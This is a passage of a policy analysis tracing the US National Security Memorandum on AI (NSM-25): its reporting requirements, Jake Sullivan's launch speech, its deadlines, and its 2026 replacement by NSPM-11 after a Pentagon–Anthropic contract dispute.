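| Reasons for each waiver | Agency leaders and the National Security Advisor; also privacy officers' annual reports, subject to secrecy |
| Inventory of high-impact uses | Agency heads and the National Security Advisor, every year |
| Report on AI oversight | The agency head every year, and the public as far as secrecy allowed |
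| Progress on tasks in the memorandum and annex | The president, every year |

*National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary organized by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted the unclassified reports among the memorandum's strengths. Its contributors included Patel and the ACLU's Toomey. With these records, an outsider could read the rules and notice if the number of waivers doubled. But the inventories would not be public, so outsiders could not pick a system and ask whether the agency had tested it. Toomey had made a similar point about OMB's rules in April 2024, warning in FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* that leaving security agencies out of the reporting rules could hide some of the riskiest uses of AI.

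People affected by these systems would mostly learn no more than the general public. The framework provided notice and redress for the government's own staff, so Toomey's complaint in Just Security's collection that the policy gave individuals neither is slightly too strong. An employee who lost access to classified information partly because of an AI system was supposed to be told and, where practicable, to have a human reconsider the decision. A traveler whom similar software had put on a watchlist had no such right. The framework suggested only that oversight officials make sure their agencies could handle complaints, which is little help to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

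Deeks's point about Congress also needs a small correction, because she wrote as if officials were still developing the framework, which had come out with the memorandum. The framework required privacy and civil liberties officers to describe every waiver in the reports they already sent to congressional committees and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board under a 2007 law. Congress would therefore have learned something about waivers without asking, though it would still have had to ask for the inventories, the test results and the annex. Patel expected little from the reports, since past ones had often been "sanitized" and short on detail.

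## The release at National Defense University and the memorandum's later fate

Sullivan announced NSM-25 on the morning of 24 October 2024 at National Defense University in Washington, which prepares officers and officials for senior posts. The National War College, one of the university's schools, hosted him. He told the students he wanted to address them in particular because Dwight Eisenhower had proposed the college just after the Second World War as a place "to develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine", and Sullivan wanted their class to do the same for AI. He also told them that carrying out the memorandum would be their job.

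There was also a practical reason to address this audience. The presidential election, which Sullivan never mentioned in the speech, was 12 days away. If his party lost, he and the other political appointees would leave in January, while most of the officers and career officials in the room would still be in government.

### What Sullivan argued

Sullivan said AI differs from nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet in how fast it advances, how hard it is to predict and who builds it. To illustrate the speed, he used the example of proteins. Scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 of them by 2018, sometimes after years of laboratory work on a single one, and by 2022 Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions.

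He said the scientists and executives he had met disagreed widely about how AI would progress. Some expected it to keep improving exponentially and to transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, so that applying existing systems would matter most. He wanted a policy that would work in either case. Like Buchanan, he said that private companies now lead AI development, and he was glad that taxpayers didn't have to pay the full cost of training models.

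His main warning was that the United States could have the best models and still lose its lead if rivals deployed theirs sooner. He compared this to having the best team and losing because "we didn't put it on the field". The warning is sound under both forecasts. If progress stalls, rivals will catch up on models, and the advantage will go to whoever uses them better. If progress speeds up, an agency that takes two years to approve a model will always be using an obsolete one. His call for "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of new clean power within a few years depends much more on the forecast of fast progress.

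Sullivan sorted the memorandum's tasks into three lines of effort:

- **Keeping the lead in developing AI.** This covered foreign talent, chips, electricity and protection from spies. He complained that federal funding for non-defense research had fallen that year, and he asked Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements, so at least some of that money was not yet secured.
- **Using AI in national security.** Agencies were to buy from companies that don't usually sell to the Pentagon, and to share computing resources because general-purpose models cost so much to train and run.
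- **Working with other countries.** He pointed to a US-led declaration on military AI that more than 50 countries had endorsed.

He was blunter about China than the memorandum was. He accused Beijing of using AI to repress its population and spread misinformation, though he also defended the Geneva talks.

Near the end, Sullivan previewed a separate policy on "AI diffusion", the spread of AI around the world. It would cover exports of the most advanced chips, other countries' access to less advanced computing power, and security standards for partnerships between American companies and foreign governments. The details were to come later. This preview may partly explain why Gavoor linked a classified document to export controls the next day.

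The official transcript stops where the conversation with the audience begins. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Gavoor recalled part of that conversation, in which Sullivan gave a more concrete military example than any in his prepared speech. He discussed a precision-guided missile whose hardware might stay the same for years but whose software might need an update every month or so to keep up with an enemy's electronic warfare.

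Gavoor also remembered Sullivan describing the memorandum as a "demand signal" to industry that much of the private sector had asked for. The political appointees were enthusiastic, as expected, but Gavoor was more impressed by the general support among career officials, many of whom had been apprehensive about using advanced AI. These are one sympathetic listener's paraphrases, but they are consistent with the speech.

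### The claim that safety rules speed adoption

Sullivan told the students that safeguards would make agencies faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, meaning that officials who doubt a system's reliability will put off using it. He compared the safeguards to early railroad safety standards, which let trains run faster because operators had more confidence in them. Buchanan used the same comparison at the CSIS event that December, adding that accidents fell as trains got faster and that aviation followed the same pattern.

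Neither man named a particular standard or gave a figure. The comparison works well for testing, since better brakes let a train go faster and good test results let a commander field a system sooner. It works less well for rules that protect someone other than the user. For example, the framework prohibited inferring people's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. Obeying that rule doesn't make an agency faster, so the rule has to be defended on the grounds that some uses are wrong even if they are quick.

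Gavoor's account supports both sides. He called the memorandum a "permissioning mechanism" for nervous officials, which is also Sullivan's argument. But he also saw "a little bit of a tension" between pushing for supremacy and holding back. He said civilian agencies were already struggling with OMB's advice to be comfortable using AI and also to red-team it heavily, meaning to attack their own systems to find faults.

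Trump later took the opposite view from Sullivan's. In the published text of NSPM-11, he accused previous administrations of imposing "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". He gave no examples, and the charge is harder to accept because in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, his own Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Biden's safeguards clearly didn't prevent those agreements, but it is unknown whether they slowed or helped them, or how strictly agencies were still applying the safeguards.

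### What the timing cost

Experts who liked the memorandum doubted that agencies could keep up with it. In Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift*, Josh Wallin of CNAS compared the job to assembling a plane while flying it. Agencies would have to hire specialists and get them security clearances before much of the work could start. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted eight tasks due within a year that were assigned wholly or partly to the AI Safety Institute, which he noted lacked significant funding and staff.

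Shea-Blymyer's colleague Sam Bresnick questioned the memorandum's focus on frontier models. He wrote that their military uses were largely unproven and that the memorandum left out the smaller models that run on drones. His first point is less convincing now, because by February 2026 there were reports that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan combat operations against Venezuela and Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

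The election threatened the memorandum more than the workload did. The Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Roll Call that a Trump administration would probably "just pull the plug" on the memorandum too. Biden had 88 days left in office when he signed it, and most of its deadlines fell after his term ended.

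| Task | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense and intelligence officials set up a working group on buying AI | 30 days | 23 November 2024 |
| Agencies' chief AI officers form a coordination group | 45 days | 8 December 2024 |
| *Change of president* | | *20 January 2025* |
| The National Security Advisor convenes agencies on faster visas | 90 days | 22 January 2025 |
| The State Department writes a strategy on international norms; the National Security Agency builds classified cyber tests | 120 days | 21 February 2025 |
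| The AI Safety Institute tries to test two frontier models and issues guidance on testing | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
| Agencies send the president their first progress reports | 270 days | 21 July 2025 |

Biden had therefore told Sullivan to hold a meeting on visas by a date two days after Sullivan would leave office, though Sullivan could have held it early. Much of the problem came from the three months between the draft's deadline and the signature. If Biden had signed on 26 July, the 90-day and 120-day tasks would have fallen due in 2024, although the 180-day tasks would still have fallen due two days after his term ended.

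Little is known about which early tasks the agencies finished. Buchanan spoke at CSIS on 9 December, the day after the 45-day deadline. Asked about the work on energy for data centers, he said, "I intend on using all 42 remaining days." He said companies had noticed permits coming through faster. He also said OpenAI had given the AI Safety Institute early access to a system it released the previous Friday, so the testing due in April had at least begun. He did not mention the working group on buying AI or the coordination group. Both would have been easy to set up, and the agencies may well have done so without announcing it.

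### Why the memorandum outlived the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This did not cancel NSM-25, a separate Biden directive that remained in effect until a president withdrew it.

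Later that January, Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to immediately review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under the revoked order, according to the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. NSM-25 clearly fell within the review, but the advisers' conclusions about it do not seem to be public. Gavoor had advised listeners to watch for rescissions in a new president's first two weeks, but the memorandum stayed in force for 501 days under Trump, more than five times as long as under Biden.

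A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, seems to have done more than the review to bring about the memorandum's replacement, NSPM-11. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, traced the dispute to two limits in Anthropic's contract in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The contract barred the use of Anthropic's model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that NSPM-11 came out of this dispute.

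### How NSPM-11 compares with NSM-25

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Its Section 3(f), a single sentence, rescinded and replaced "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The memorandum does not define "associated guidance", but the phrase almost certainly covers the governance framework.

| Subject | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Agencies should use frontier models quickly and make them easier to buy | The same, with several competing suppliers and a review of purchasing within 120 days |
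| Safeguards | A public framework with nine prohibited uses and minimum practices for high-impact AI | Broad principles, with a detailed governance policy due within 90 days |
| Testing | The AI Safety Institute tests companies' models if they volunteer | Defense and intelligence agencies write standard test methods for their own systems |
| Classified annex | Existed when Biden signed | Due within 90 days |

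The biggest addition concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. Both directives allow waivers of up to a year, Biden's for skipping a safeguard and Trump's for keeping a supplier the agency would otherwise have to drop.

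The White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and made the government depend on single vendors. It did not identify the mandates. Gavoor had predicted in 2024 that the civil rights provisions would be the most politically exposed, so the White House probably meant those.

The complaint about vendors has some merit. Sullivan had wanted agencies to buy from a wider range of companies, but Gavoor had warned that faster purchasing would make it harder to keep a few big suppliers from becoming entrenched.

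EPIC objected most strongly to the loss of the framework. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticized Trump for offering "lip service" to constitutional rights and little information on how agencies should protect them. Judging by the public text, this criticism is largely right. Trump barred the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. Gavoor had called some of Biden's prohibitions "tautological" for the same reason. NSPM-11 also doesn't repeat the rule that kept a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. EPIC also noted that Trump referred to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law protects noncitizens in the United States too.

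Michael Horowitz, the other Council on Foreign Relations expert, saw "more continuity than change" apart from the rhetoric. He had helped write the Biden-era policies as a Pentagon official, which gave him some reason to want them to last, but Shanahan also saw no dramatic break. Both thought much depended on how the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons, a revision Trump wanted within 90 days. Horowitz doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, however good the wording. Nguyen thought the directive required speed and safeguards together, which is close to what Sullivan had argued at the university. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

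Other readers disagreed even about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from governance first to speed first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) saw a turn toward caution in NSPM-11 and an executive order on AI security that Trump had signed three days earlier. Small Wars Journal compared Trump's directive with Biden's, while Klare compared it with the greater freedom Trump had given AI companies in 2025.

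### The missing rules and Buchanan's forecast

The new governance policy and the new annex were both due on 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether either came out on time. The government could issue a classified annex without telling anyone, but it would be harder to justify keeping a general policy on AI safeguards secret. The White House had written in the 2024 framework that either the framework or OMB's civilian rules would govern every federal use of AI. After 5 June the framework was gone and the civilian rules still applied only to ordinary systems, so national security AI had to rely on existing law and whatever rules each agency kept until a new policy took effect.

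Trump also took the job of writing that policy from the Deputies Committee and gave it jointly to OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body whose structure he set out in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*. He told them to match the civilian rules as closely as was appropriate, much as Biden had told his own drafters.

In December 2024 Buchanan forecast "far more continuity than not continuity" on AI under Trump. He was mostly right about the memorandum's tasks. Trump kept the push to bring frontier models into government, build secure computing facilities, recruit technical staff and help companies protect their models from theft. He left out Biden's provisions on visas for foreign experts and on international norms.

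Buchanan was less successful in predicting who would do the work. He had told the CSIS audience that he saw no reason why the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing wouldn't have support from both parties. Trump gave the institute no role in NSPM-11 and did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce. Voluntary testing before release survived in the executive order on AI security of 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, that order asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it puts the National Security Agency in charge of designing the process.
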